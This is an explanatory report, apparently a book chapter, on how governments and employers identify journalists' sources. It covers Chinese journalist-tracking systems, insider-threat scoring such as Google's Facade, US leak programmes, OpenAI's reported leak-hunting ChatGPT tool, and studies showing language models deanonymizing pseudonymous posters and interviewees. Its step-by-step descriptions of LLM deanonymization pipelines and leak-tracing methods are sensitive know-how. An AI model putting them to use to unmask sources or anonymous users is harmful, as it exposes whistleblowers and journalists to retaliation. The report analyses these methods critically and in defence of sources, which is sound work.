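A government that already knows who the journalists are can put their names in a database and have software report where they go, with no need for a classifier to identify them. In July 2021 the police department of Henan, a Chinese province of 99 million people, invited bids for such a system. Reuters' *Chinese province targets journalists, foreign students with planned new surveillance system* (2021) describes the tender, which ran to nearly 200 pages.

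The police wanted 3,000 facial-recognition cameras connected to national and regional databases. The system had to recognise faces partly covered by a mask or glasses, and at least 2,000 officials and police officers would use it. It would sort journalists into red, yellow and green categories, with red for the highest risk. It would warn the police if a journalist checked into a hotel, bought a ticket or crossed the provincial border. The tender also covered international students, whom the police wanted to follow through their phones and travel bookings.

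*Punishing Journalists PRC Province's Latest Mass Surveillance Project* (2021), by IPVM, the surveillance research firm that discovered the tender, adds that a warning could depend on the purpose of a journalist's trip and the nature of their reporting. The tender called for police to tail "suspicious persons" and handle journalists according to their category. IPVM translates the word for "handle" as "deal with" or "punish" and concludes that the police planned to use physical force. Reuters uses the milder "dealt with". The word alone does not prove that the police planned violence, but the tender provides for more than passive monitoring.

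In September 2021 Henan awarded a 5 million yuan (about $782,000) contract to the technology company Neusoft, which had two months to finish the work. Reuters could not establish whether the system operated, and the procurement documents show only what the police ordered and whom they paid. The province took the tender offline after Reuters and IPVM asked about it. The tender specified cloud software from Huawei, which told IPVM it had no knowledge of the project.

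Unlike SKYNET, the Henan design would rely on officials to decide which journalists were risky and on fixed rules to trigger many of the warnings. A hotel registration tied to an official identity document leaves little doubt about who has arrived, so the base-rate problem that produced thousands of false alarms in Pakistan hardly applies to a warning based on one. A camera could still mistake one face for another.

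In 2021 Reuters found no documents from other parts of China that identified journalists as specific surveillance targets. Then in 2026 a cybersecurity researcher who writes as NetAskari found an unsecured police dashboard for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. The dashboard had entries for nearly 12,000 people, including more than 300 foreign journalists, according to OODA Loop's *How China Keeps Tabs on Foreigners*.

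The dashboard was a demonstration version, but Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) notes that it contained real people's information. A page for searching journalists' files covered foreign reporters based in Beijing around 2021. NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes* reports that it included their passport numbers, private phone numbers, and photographs that appeared to come from their visa applications. None of these journalists lived in Zhangjiakou, and NetAskari believes the database was mainly for police to check people who arrived there.

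*New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a system that gave some journalists a "trackable" tag, which could automatically alert police when they entered the area. The system could also record a person's train carriage and seat number and import photographs from ski resort ticket gates. It linked people in an interaction graph based on how often cameras captured them together. Two people can be linked this way even if they never phone or message each other, and leaving a phone at home would not remove the link.

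Advance notice of a reporter's arrival may endanger a source more than a suspicion score does. Police can watch whom the reporter meets, and Zheng warns that they can then call and intimidate those people. The evidence for this use is weaker than the evidence for the database. The dashboard shows what the software could do, but there is no public proof that police used it to identify a particular source.

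Another NetAskari post, *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, describes a police platform that combined hotel check-ins, train and air travel, call records and bank records, and warned officers when a "high risk" person arrived in their area. An officer needed a login and internal permissions, but no court order. An American prosecutor would usually have to demand these records from several companies, any of which could object.

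Chinese police are also trying to predict behaviour. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026) reports that local governments were deploying AI systems to track people, analyse their behaviour and predict unrest. The *Financial Times* learned this from over a dozen procurement documents and from people who knew about the contracts. As with finding couriers, predicting unrest is difficult because very few of the people under observation will do what the police are looking for.

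Much less is known about comparable systems elsewhere. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that intelligence agencies can probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, but do so almost entirely in secret. Outsiders therefore have no recent equivalent of the SKYNET slides and cannot calculate how many innocent people such a system flags.

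## Watching employees for signs of a leak

Employers can score their own staff using much better data than the NSA had about phones in Pakistan. They know everyone's name, job and manager, and they can log most of what people do on a work computer. Investigators usually start comparing access logs with contact records after a leak is published. An insider-threat system runs all the time, so it may flag an employee who has collected documents but hasn't yet given them to anyone.

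Employers have good reasons to watch their employees. Google wants to catch those who work for a foreign state or sell users' data, as well as honest ones whom an outsider has tricked (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024, *Facade*). The US Federal Reserve's inspector general found that an employee had repeatedly moved sensitive files to unencrypted devices before retiring in July 2024 (Bracken, 2026, *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds*). An alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI has led researchers to call for tighter controls on what staff at AI companies can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*).

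### From logs to a score

The software starts with log entries for logins, files, print jobs, emails and removable drives. It turns them into features, such as the number of pages someone prints in a day, and learns what is normal for each person. A simple anomaly score measures how far today's number is from that person's average, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the number usually varies):

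z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's number, μ is the person's average and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the water agency engineer spends one long day gathering evidence about the lead.

| Feature | Her daily average | Standard deviation | That day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 20 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Pages printed | 6 | 4 | 34 | 7 |
| Minutes logged in after 6 p.m. | 10 | 15 | 70 | 4 |

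The three scores add up to 16. If almost everyone else's total is below 5, she goes to the top of the list and an analyst looks at her records. The formula doesn't work for something she has never done before, because σ is then zero. An employer might use a fixed rule for those cases, such as an alert the first time anyone plugs in a removable drive.

Comparing an employee with her team can change how unusual her activity looks. If she opens 45 files on a day when a big report is due, and her colleagues open an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 10, she is only half a standard deviation above the team's average.

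Many alerts will come from chance. If the daily numbers followed a bell curve, each feature would rise more than three standard deviations above its average on about one day in 740. With 2,000 employees and ten features, that is about 27 alerts a day. Real work has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true number would probably be higher.

Facade, which Google has used since 2018, scores how unusual it is for someone in a particular job to open a particular file. One neural network turns facts about the employee, such as whom they meet and whose code they review, into an embedding. Another turns the list of people who have opened the file before into a second embedding. The further apart the two embeddings are, the higher the score.

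Google had too few known attacks to train on, so the researchers created suspicious examples by matching real file openings with the wrong employees. If Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a chip design, the training data would also include Alice opening the chip design and Bob opening the budget. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an ideal model trained this way ranks events by their lift:

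lift = P(file | employee's job and contacts) / P(file)

Suppose a certain budget accounts for one in 10,000 file openings across the company, but one in 500 of those by accountants and one in a million of those by engineers. Dividing each group's rate by the company-wide rate gives a lift of 20 for accountants and 0.01 for engineers. A lower lift means a higher suspicion score, so an engineer who opens the budget scores higher than an accountant who does. A file is not suspicious just because few people open it.

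Facade then discards alerts about files that several people in similar jobs opened at around the same time, since those people probably had a business reason. It combines the remaining alerts into one score per person for the past week.

### Why a whistleblower looks like a thief

The engineer's scores would be the same if she were copying the files for a competitor, because the logs record that she printed 34 pages but not why.

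Online Journalism Blog's *The machine that learns how to stop whistleblowers* describes a slide from a 2016 talk on detecting threats with machine learning. In the slide, an employee gives himself extra access rights, copies a sensitive document to another part of the network and sends it out in pieces through several Twitter accounts. The speaker was describing a malicious insider, but a frightened whistleblower might do the same. The blog adds that a whistleblower's precautions can be as revealing as their mistakes.

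A simple anomaly score may even be better at catching whistleblowers than spies. If the engineer opened her 25 extra files one per day, each day would add only 0.2 to her score. A trained spy who expects monitoring may work that slowly, but someone who has just discovered wrongdoing and fears that a manager will delete the evidence probably won't.

Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect a rogue employee who misuses files directly relevant to their own job. If the engineer works on lead testing, opening the report would probably look normal. An accountant who opened the same report to check a rumour about the lead would be more likely to get a high score, even though checking a rumour before reporting it is the responsible thing to do.

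Facade is also trained as if the organisation's past behaviour were innocent. In one experiment, the researchers added simulated attacks to the training data, labelled as normal. Facade could still find some of them when the data contained up to 16 copies, but it did worse than chance with 256. Real misconduct could be missed in the same way if it were common enough. If managers at the water agency routinely buried test results, their activity would look normal, and an employee who looked into it would stand out.

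### Tests on an invented company

Researchers can rarely get real logs with the thieves labelled, so they mostly use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, Carnegie Mellon University's simulation of a company's staff and their computer activity. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes two widely used versions.

| | Version r4.2 | Version r5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious employees | 70 (7%) | 99 (5%) |
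| Logged actions | 32,770,222 | 79,856,664 |
| Malicious actions | 7,316 (0.022%) | 10,306 (0.013%) |

Malicious actions are so rare that overall accuracy means little, as in the search for couriers. But the r4.2 dataset contains an unrealistically high share of malicious employees. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) notes that r4.2 is a "dense" version with many insiders.

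This can make a system look much more reliable than it would be in a real workplace. Suppose it catches 90 percent of malicious employees and flags 1 percent of the others. In r4.2 it would flag 63 malicious employees and about 9 innocent ones, so 87 percent of the people it flagged would be guilty. At the water agency, which has only one leaker, almost everyone it flagged would be innocent.

The simulated innocent employees are also too predictable. CERT generates their activity by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues warn that false positive rates measured on it may therefore understate those in a large company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which offers a newer synthetic dataset for testing language models, adds that CERT lacks chat threads and other records typical of a modern office. *Chimera* (2025) reports that the real logs in a dataset called TWOS show more authentic behaviour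 but are limited in scale, and that another dataset of real Windows use has no labelled threats.

Some researchers make the task even easier. *Log2Sig* (2025) reports tests on 30 users who had all behaved anomalously. Such a test can show whether a model picks out the right activity, but not how often it would flag an innocent employee. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) trained its model on normal behaviour from before and after each attack, but a live system would have only the earlier records.

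Malicious training examples are also scarce. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) had 84 malicious activity sequences from r5.2 to train on, against 146,721 normal ones. A common remedy, which *MambaITD* (2025) used, is to create artificial malicious examples by blending existing ones. This gives a model more examples to learn from, but they are variations on the same few attacks.

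*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports weaker results. Its test on r4.2 covered 76,622 days of individual employees' activity, of which 966, or 1.3 percent, were malicious. In the most precise setup, 22.5 percent of the flagged days were malicious, about 18 times the rate expected by chance, and the rest were false alarms. Another method raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but found almost none of the attackers. The paper wrongly describes CERT as data from a real company, but the employees, including those falsely flagged, were simulated.

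### Ten audits a day at Google

The best public evidence about false alarms in a real workplace comes from Google. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information unrelated to their normal work, such as plans for the next hardware product. Kantchelian and colleagues then tested whether Facade could pick out the volunteers among more than 100,000 staff.

The most suspicious single action was easy to find, with a false positive rate below 0.0003 percent. But to detect three of the four types of attack, analysts would have had to check one in every 10,000 events, or thousands a day. Ranking people instead of events worked much better. With ten audits a day, analysts would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers, assuming they recognised every attacker they audited.

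The researchers describe the false positive rate as below 0.01 percent, but that is the share of staff audited each day. Ten audits a day is 3,650 a year, or about one for every 27 employees if the company has 100,000, though some people could be audited more than once. Of the 140 audits over the two-week exercise, at least 136, or 97 percent, would not have found a new volunteer, even though there were 15 attackers to find.

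An audit can harm a whistleblower, even though it is not an accusation and most of the people audited might never learn about it. It can do so even if it clears them of theft. An analyst who checks why the engineer printed 34 pages will learn that she has been collecting evidence about lead, and the analyst works for the agency the engineer is about to report.

### The US government's programme

In October 2011 President Obama ordered every federal agency with access to classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat programme. The policy that followed in 2012 covers espionage, violence and unauthorised disclosure of classified information, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* criticises this grouping in its title.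 Agencies need some of the same monitoring for these threats, but a person who leaks evidence of misconduct has very different aims from a spy.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) requires agencies to monitor much more than metadata. On classified networks, they must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and collect the full content of emails and chats. Analysts set "triggers" that raise an alert. They then check for an innocent explanation, and may open an inquiry or refer the case to the FBI. The policy makes monitoring unclassified networks optional, and some agencies do it.

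Analysts can also combine computer records with personnel files. The guide lists performance reviews, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints among the useful records. Personnel records can clear someone, for example if they show that a new assignment explains why an employee suddenly opened unfamiliar files. They could also make an employee who has complained about discrimination seem to hold a grudge.

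Obama's order states that the programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But it also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so an employee can't sue an agency simply for breaking that rule.

The guide distinguishes lawful whistleblowing from "the unlawful act of leaking" by who receives the information. Giving a classified report to an authorised inspector general can be lawful, but giving it to a reporter is not. The distinction is less simple for unclassified information, because the Whistleblower Protection Act can protect some disclosures to the press.

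The rule is hard to apply to anomaly scores because monitoring can flag employees before they have told anyone, and software can't exclude a lawful disclosure that hasn't happened yet. When the engineer prints the report, she may not have decided whether to take it to an inspector general, a reporter or nobody.

An insider threat programme may learn that an employee has contacted an inspector general. The National Insider Threat Task Force tells agencies to have a procedure for requesting sensitive records, including those held by inspectors general. If an inspector general refuses a request, some agencies let a higher official decide.

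Wagner (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that a watchdog found the NSA's nondisclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law, and that the agency routinely failed to teach staff about their rights. Employees who don't know which disclosures are lawful are less likely to choose a protected channel.

The government also promotes insider-threat programmes outside classified work. In September 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated its guide to help organisations deal with physical and computer threats from insiders, according to *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026).

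### ICE and ZeroFox

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security signed a $15 million contract with ZeroFox, a company that uses AI to look for leaked data on social media and the dark web. The software is for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). At the end of August, ICE's acting director, David Venturella, told all staff in an email that ZeroFox would help protect them from doxing, the publication of personal details to expose someone.

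ICE employees leaked the email, and The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm to Hide the Identities* (2026) reported it on 2 September. Neither the email nor the contract explains how the initiative will work, and ICE and ZeroFox did not answer the outlet's questions.

An ICE official who spoke anonymously said the software "sounds like inside surveillance" and feared that ICE might use it to find whistleblowers and critics of the Trump administration. No public evidence shows that ICE has done so. The fear is understandable, since the homeland security secretary has called leakers a threat to national security and wants to prosecute them, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DHS calls leaks a threat*.

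Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told The Intercept that such a use was "plausible". He suggested that ICE could plant information and see whether it reached a reporter. One way to do this, without an anomaly score or machine learning, would be to give each employee a slightly different version of a memo and see which version appears online. Using two possible wordings for each of 11 details would produce 2,048 versions, enough for everyone at the water agency.

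Planted information can also lead to false accusations. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models an employer that plants decoys and accuses someone only after that person has had enough suspicious contacts with the decoys. Requiring more evidence reduces false accusations if nothing else changes. But that benefit can disappear if the employer adds decoys or watches for longer to catch as many malicious insiders as before. A decoy that appeared to show misconduct would also tend to catch the employees who report misconduct.

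ZeroFox has misjudged people before. In 2015 it sent Baltimore police a list of "threat actors" that classified organisers of peaceful Black Lives Matter protests as physical threats. Its co-founders said the classifications were probably based on follower counts, and that "physical" meant the organisers were active in real life rather than online.

### Keeping lawful disclosures out of the data

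An agency could remove records of contact with inspectors general from its monitoring data before any software scores them. It would list the inspectors general's email addresses, phone numbers and complaint pages, and delete matching entries. If the engineer emailed 34 pages to an inspector general, the software would then have no record of a large attachment to flag. The filter would also have to cover screen captures and keystrokes, or the system might still record her filling in the complaint form. The filter wouldn't remove the record of the day of printing that gave her a score of 16.

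The safeguards in the National Insider Threat Task Force's 2024 guide are mostly procedural. Lawyers review the triggers, and several agencies require analysts to consult whistleblower specialists during an inquiry. Some agencies also monitor the analysts. These measures could protect the engineer after an alert, but only if the people involved are willing to stop an inquiry that their managers may want.

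Google also keeps private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing out of Facade, so a confidential meeting with a company lawyer would not affect an employee's score. The company checks whether certain categories of employees appear too often among the people Facade flags.

An inspector general could check whether an insider-threat programme reviews whistleblowers more often than other employees. Suppose 2 percent of an agency's staff had contacted the inspector general in the past year, but 10 percent of the employees whom the programme's analysts reviewed had done so. The system might be flagging people for gathering evidence, or managers might be using it to retaliate. To run the check safely, the programme would have to give the inspector general its list of reviewed employees, because sending the complainants' names to the programme would expose them.

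## Matching published words to people with language models

Comparing access lists by hand works only if investigators know which document leaked. Often they don't, because the newspaper hasn't published a document and the reporter has paraphrased everything. The information may have come from a report, a chat channel or an email that 50 people received. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help find the original text because they can match passages by meaning even when the wording differs.

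Suppose the water agency reads in a newspaper that lead turned up in 11 of 40 homes, and that managers talked about keeping quiet until after a budget vote. The agency gives the article to a language model that can search its files. The model matches the 11 homes to the lead report and the talk about the budget vote to a chat channel. Neither text names the source, but the metadata lists 40 people who accessed the report and 12 members of the channel. If three people are on both lists, the agency has narrowed its suspects from 2,000 employees to three without knowing beforehand what had leaked.

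The same search can clear the source and leave only innocent people. The engineer might have read about the budget vote in an email thread that the model overlooked. If the model has a 90 percent chance of finding every copy of each fact in an article with three facts, there is a 27 percent chance that it misses a copy of at least one. It also can't find facts that people shared only in unrecorded conversations.

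### OpenAI's search for leakers

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looks for leakers in roughly this way. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff give its text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The tool suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The Information's reporter Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in *Source* that the tool checks news articles against access logs.

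The report relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool. The account is plausible, since a company can usually search its own systems without a court order. OpenAI engineers have also presented an internal AI agent that draws on Slack messages and Google Docs. The Decoder speculates that this agent could be used to catch leakers.

Two later events at OpenAI don't settle the matter. The company parted with three researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. In its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October 2026), it credited "our investigation" and did not mention the tool. Later that month, an OpenAI engineer was criminally charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device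 found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). AI helped catch him, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, but finding a hidden recorder is a different task from tracing a news article to its source.

### The Director's Initiatives Group

A US government group reportedly wanted to analyse a much larger collection of messages. Tulsi Gabbard became director of national intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, in February 2025. The next month she announced an investigation of the agencies' secure chat systems, partly to find people who had leaked to the press, according to Government Executive's *US spy chief probing classified chat rooms to pursue leakers*. On 23 April she said she had referred two people to the Justice Department for alleged leaks, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Tulsi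 Gabbard targets press, leakers as national intelligence director* (2025).

Between those two announcements, her office (ODNI) set up the Director's Initiatives Group. ODNI's press release, *DNI Gabbard Establishes Task Force to Restore Trust in the Intelligence Community* (2025), presented the group as a way to restore transparency and accountability. A later ODNI web page, *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, lists "exposing unauthorized disclosures of classified intelligence" among the group's aims and pursuing leaks among the work already under way.

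In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the group had sought emails and chat logs from the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. According to Marcus, in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, unnamed insiders told the newspaper that the group wanted to use AI tools to find employees who opposed the administration's agenda, but that it had not obtained the data. They also warned that such a large collection would be a "treasure trove" for foreign spies.

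Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, dismissed the story as "falsehoods from anonymous sources who lack credibility". In her full statement, which Newsmax published, she attacked the newspaper and its sources but did not address whether the group had asked for the messages.

ODNI confirmed that the group pursued leaks, while only the *Post*'s sources described a plan to analyse messages with AI, and they described it as a search for disloyalty. The same collection could serve both purposes, but no public document shows that the group used AI to look for a journalist's source. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Lofgren (2025), six House Democrats asked the intelligence agencies' inspector general whether the group had accessed the content or metadata of employees' communications, whether it had combined them in a new database, and which contractors' technology it used.

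Gabbard told Reuters on 10 February that she had wound the group down and moved its members to other teams (*Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force*, 2026). Her office described it as a temporary project that had come to an end. Two sources blamed missteps, including mistakenly linking a federal security worker to the pipe bombs planted in Washington before the Capitol riot of January 2021. The office denied any mistake and said the law required it to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. Neither the sources nor the office attributed the link to AI.

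Gabbard left in June 2026. The current director, Jay Clayton, has since removed a team she created to declassify old files, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026).

### Matching texts by the details in them

OpenAI's reported tool finds where information was kept. A language model can also look for clues about the person who wrote or said something, such as their job, home town or hobby. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested how well this works on people who post online under pseudonyms in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026).

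Suppose the engineer posts on a forum as "riverotter". The attack has four steps:

1. A language model reads her posts and extracts details that could identify her, such as "tests drinking water", "kayaks" and "moved from Ohio".
2. Another model turns this summary into an embedding, and the program finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest.
3. A language model compares the best matches, often the top 100, and either picks one or declines to answer. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
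4. The program scores its confidence in each match and keeps only those above a cutoff.

With a strict cutoff, the program names fewer people but makes fewer mistakes. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. Recall is the share of the people it is looking for that it correctly identifies. If the program looks for 100 people, names 50 and gets 45 right, its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 45 percent.

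To check the answers, the researchers needed people whose identities they already knew. For one test, they found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then removed the links and other direct identifiers. For the other two tests, they split the activity of individual Reddit users into two halves and tried to match the halves.

| What the program had to match | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Recall of an older method |
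|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Posts on Reddit's main film forum to posts on smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| A Reddit user's earlier comments to comments at least a year later | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | Close to 0% |

A separate analysis in the paper gives 33.0 percent for the same number of candidates and the same precision, which makes the first result less certain. Both figures are far higher than that of the older method, which compared fixed lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages. Most of the improvement at this precision came from the third step, as the embeddings alone found only 4.4 percent.

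The film test was harder because the program could use only opinions about films. At 90 percent precision, it found 3.1 percent of people who had discussed one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more. A source who posts often is therefore at much greater risk than one who posts once.

Lermen and colleagues also gave summaries of anonymised profiles to an AI agent that could search the web on its own. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person for 25. It identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit and got five wrong. It also identified nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice and got one wrong. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, which makes it affordable to investigate people who would not have been worth hours of a detective's time.

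These people were probably easier to identify than a careful source, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide. The Reddit users in the third test had also written at least 100 comments in each half of their history.

### More candidates and missing candidates

Recall falls as the number of candidates grows, but not quickly. The LinkedIn test gave these results at 90 percent precision:

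| Candidates | Recall with all steps | Recall with embeddings only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (estimate) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (estimate) | 27.4% | 0% |

The full method's performance falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates. Matching people by their text can decline less than matching them by patterns of direct phone contacts, because a few unusual details, such as a rare job in a small town, may rule out almost everyone. The estimates for the largest groups are rough because they extend a line fitted to much smaller groups.

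In these tests, as in Creţu and colleagues' experiment with phone records, the right person was always among the candidates, which a leak investigator can't assume. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how missing candidates affect precision:

precision = (π × T) / (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of people sought who are among the candidates. T is the share of those people whom the program names correctly, and W is the share for whom it names someone else. F is the share of people not among the candidates for whom it names someone anyway. Suppose T is 50 percent and W and F are both 5 percent. If everyone sought is among the candidates, 91 percent of the names the program gives are right. If only one person in ten is among them, half of the names are right.

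The researchers report that a strict enough cutoff solves this problem. Even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, they say, their method would still find at least 9 percent of such people at 90 percent precision. That requires F, the false-match rate, to be no higher than about one in a million, but the experiment included only 5,000 people without a match. Finding no false matches among 5,000 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the names would be right. The result suggests the method could work on very large populations, but it is much weaker evidence than the tests in which everyone had a match.

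AI companies have rules on using their models for surveillance, but Lermen and colleagues doubt that a company could reliably block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

### Identifying people from an interview

Like an anonymous source quoted in a newspaper, someone interviewed for research may have their words published without their name. On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Within weeks, Li had linked some of the scientists' interviews to published research (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026).

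A language model picked out 24 interviews in which the scientist discussed a specific publication. An AI agent then searched the web for works that matched the description and rated its confidence in each. It found matches with "very high" confidence for seven interviews. Li checked them by hand and accepted six, which is a quarter of the 24 but only 5 percent of all the scientists. Some matches were to a thesis, which identifies the interviewee because it has only one author. A match to a paper with several authors narrows the candidates to a short list. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

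Lermen and colleagues later searched 33 of the interviews and judged that they had correctly identified nine scientists and misidentified two. They could not be certain, because nobody has published the true names.

Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. The company called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A confidential source has a stronger claim to anonymity than these participants, because the journalist has promised secrecy.

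In several interviews, follow-up questions drew out details that together identified the scientist, though no single answer did. Reporters also ask follow-up questions, and they often print some of the answers to show that a source is credible. Suppose a newspaper quotes "a chemist with 15 years at the agency who once tested wells abroad". If the agency has 100 chemists, 30 percent have been there that long and 10 percent have worked abroad, about three people fit the description, assuming length of service and work abroad are unrelated.

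The agency could work this out from its personnel files without AI. Language models matter more if the details are scattered through old CVs, chat messages and meeting notes, or if an employer wants to check every anonymous quotation about it from the past ten years. An outsider would have a harder time, because Li could search for published research, but few employees' daily work appears on the web. A newspaper also prints only part of an interview, so the reporter can leave out the well tests abroad.

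### Writing style

Authorship attribution is the attempt to recognise a writer by how they write. Traditional methods use features such as sentence structure and the frequency of function words, common words like "which" and "of" that writers choose without much thought. Researchers try to ignore the topic so that they don't mistake two people who write about lead for the same author. Lermen and colleagues instead relied mainly on what people wrote about.

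Short quotations contain little evidence of style. Suppose the engineer uses "which" once in every 100 words and a colleague uses it once in every 200. In 10,000 words of email, she would use it about 100 times and the colleague about 50, a difference too large to be chance. In a 20-word quotation, the word probably won't appear, whichever of them said it. A model can combine many features, but each is similarly weak in a short text, so a model's success on long texts is little evidence that it can identify who said a short quotation.

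Editing weakens the evidence further. An editor may shorten sentences and apply the newspaper's spelling, and a reporter who took notes by hand may not have the source's exact words. A comparison could pick up the newspaper's habits instead of the source's. A long text that the source wrote alone, such as an anonymous opinion article or a letter to a regulator, is much riskier for the source. The employer may have years of emails from every suspect to compare it with.

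Accuracy also depends on the number of suspects. PAN, a long-running series of public competitions, tests whether software can tell if two texts have the same author, using collections of about 100 authors. A short list in a leak investigation is close to that size. A search of a whole country would cover far more people, and Rocher and colleagues' results suggest that it would be much less accurate.

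### Paraphrases and confident mistakes

A reporter who paraphrases a source removes most of the evidence of style and can also drop personal details. Paraphrasing does much less to stop a search like the one OpenAI reportedly runs, because the article still contains the facts. If only five employees knew about the budget vote, rewording it leaves the same five suspects. The reporter would have to omit the fact or confirm it with someone else.

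Removing details can stop a language model from identifying someone. A 2024 study of court decisions, which Lermen and colleagues cite, found that the best models of the time identified many people from Wikipedia text but did poorly on anonymised rulings. Newer models may do better. In the film test, letting a model reason for longer doubled recall at 99 percent precision, from 1.4 to 2.8 percent.

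Matches with high confidence scores can still be wrong. The publication in Li's seventh "very high" match was probably not the project the scientist had described. Many of the authors were the same, but the scientist's project seemed to be still under review. When Lermen and colleagues' agent named an academic on Reddit, it was wrong 28 percent of the time. In a leak investigation, a wrong match could lead to an innocent employee having their phone searched or losing their job.

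Language models can also produce convincing reasons for a wrong answer. Suppose an anonymous source calls the lead problem "a slow leak in public trust", and the model finds the same phrase in one employee's emails. Its output might describe such a coincidence as very unlikely. That would be true of two strangers, but the employee and the source may both have heard the phrase from their manager at a meeting. Most candidates in the online tests had never worked together, so the error rates from those tests could understate how often a model would be wrong about colleagues.

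An investigator could test a match by removing the suspect's emails and running the search again. If the model then matches the published text to another employee with nearly the same confidence, the first match was weak evidence.

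## Finding contact hidden by encryption and anonymity networks

Paraphrasing a source does little good if investigators can see that the source contacted the reporter. Several people prosecuted in US leak cases had contacted a journalist by ordinary phone or email, so a company held a record of the contact. A more careful source might use an encrypted app, or Tor, a free network that hides which websites a person visits. Investigators can then try traffic analysis, which uses the size and timing of data they can't read.

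Encryption leaves traffic patterns largely intact. Video arrives in regular bursts, a chat sends small packets in both directions, and a web page loads in a short rush. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) proved in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* that, under certain conditions, a system built for efficiency must leak some information if at least two kinds of activity produce measurably different traffic. The leak may be far too small to identify anyone, so experiments are needed to measure the practical danger.

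### How Tor works

*InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3 million people use Tor each day and that in May 2026 it had roughly 10,000 relays, which are servers run mostly by volunteers. Suppose the water agency engineer opens a newspaper's tips page in Tor Browser. Her computer chooses three relays and wraps her request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer. The first, called the guard, passes the request to the middle relay, which passes it to the exit relay, which contacts the newspaper.

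Of the three relays, only the guard has the engineer's internet address, and only the exit has the address of the site she is visiting. Her internet provider can see that she is connected to a guard, and so can the agency if she uses the office network. Her computer usually keeps the same guard for months, but it switches to a new circuit, the path through all three relays, about every ten minutes.

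Some sites are onion services, which run entirely inside Tor. A visitor doesn't need an exit relay to reach one, and Tor hides the server's location as well as the visitor's. News organisations often use onion services to receive documents.

Web pages have to load quickly, so Tor doesn't hold data back for long. A burst of data that enters the network therefore leaves a moment later with much the same pattern of timing and volume. Tor's designers accepted this weakness and never aimed to protect users from someone who can watch traffic across much of the internet.

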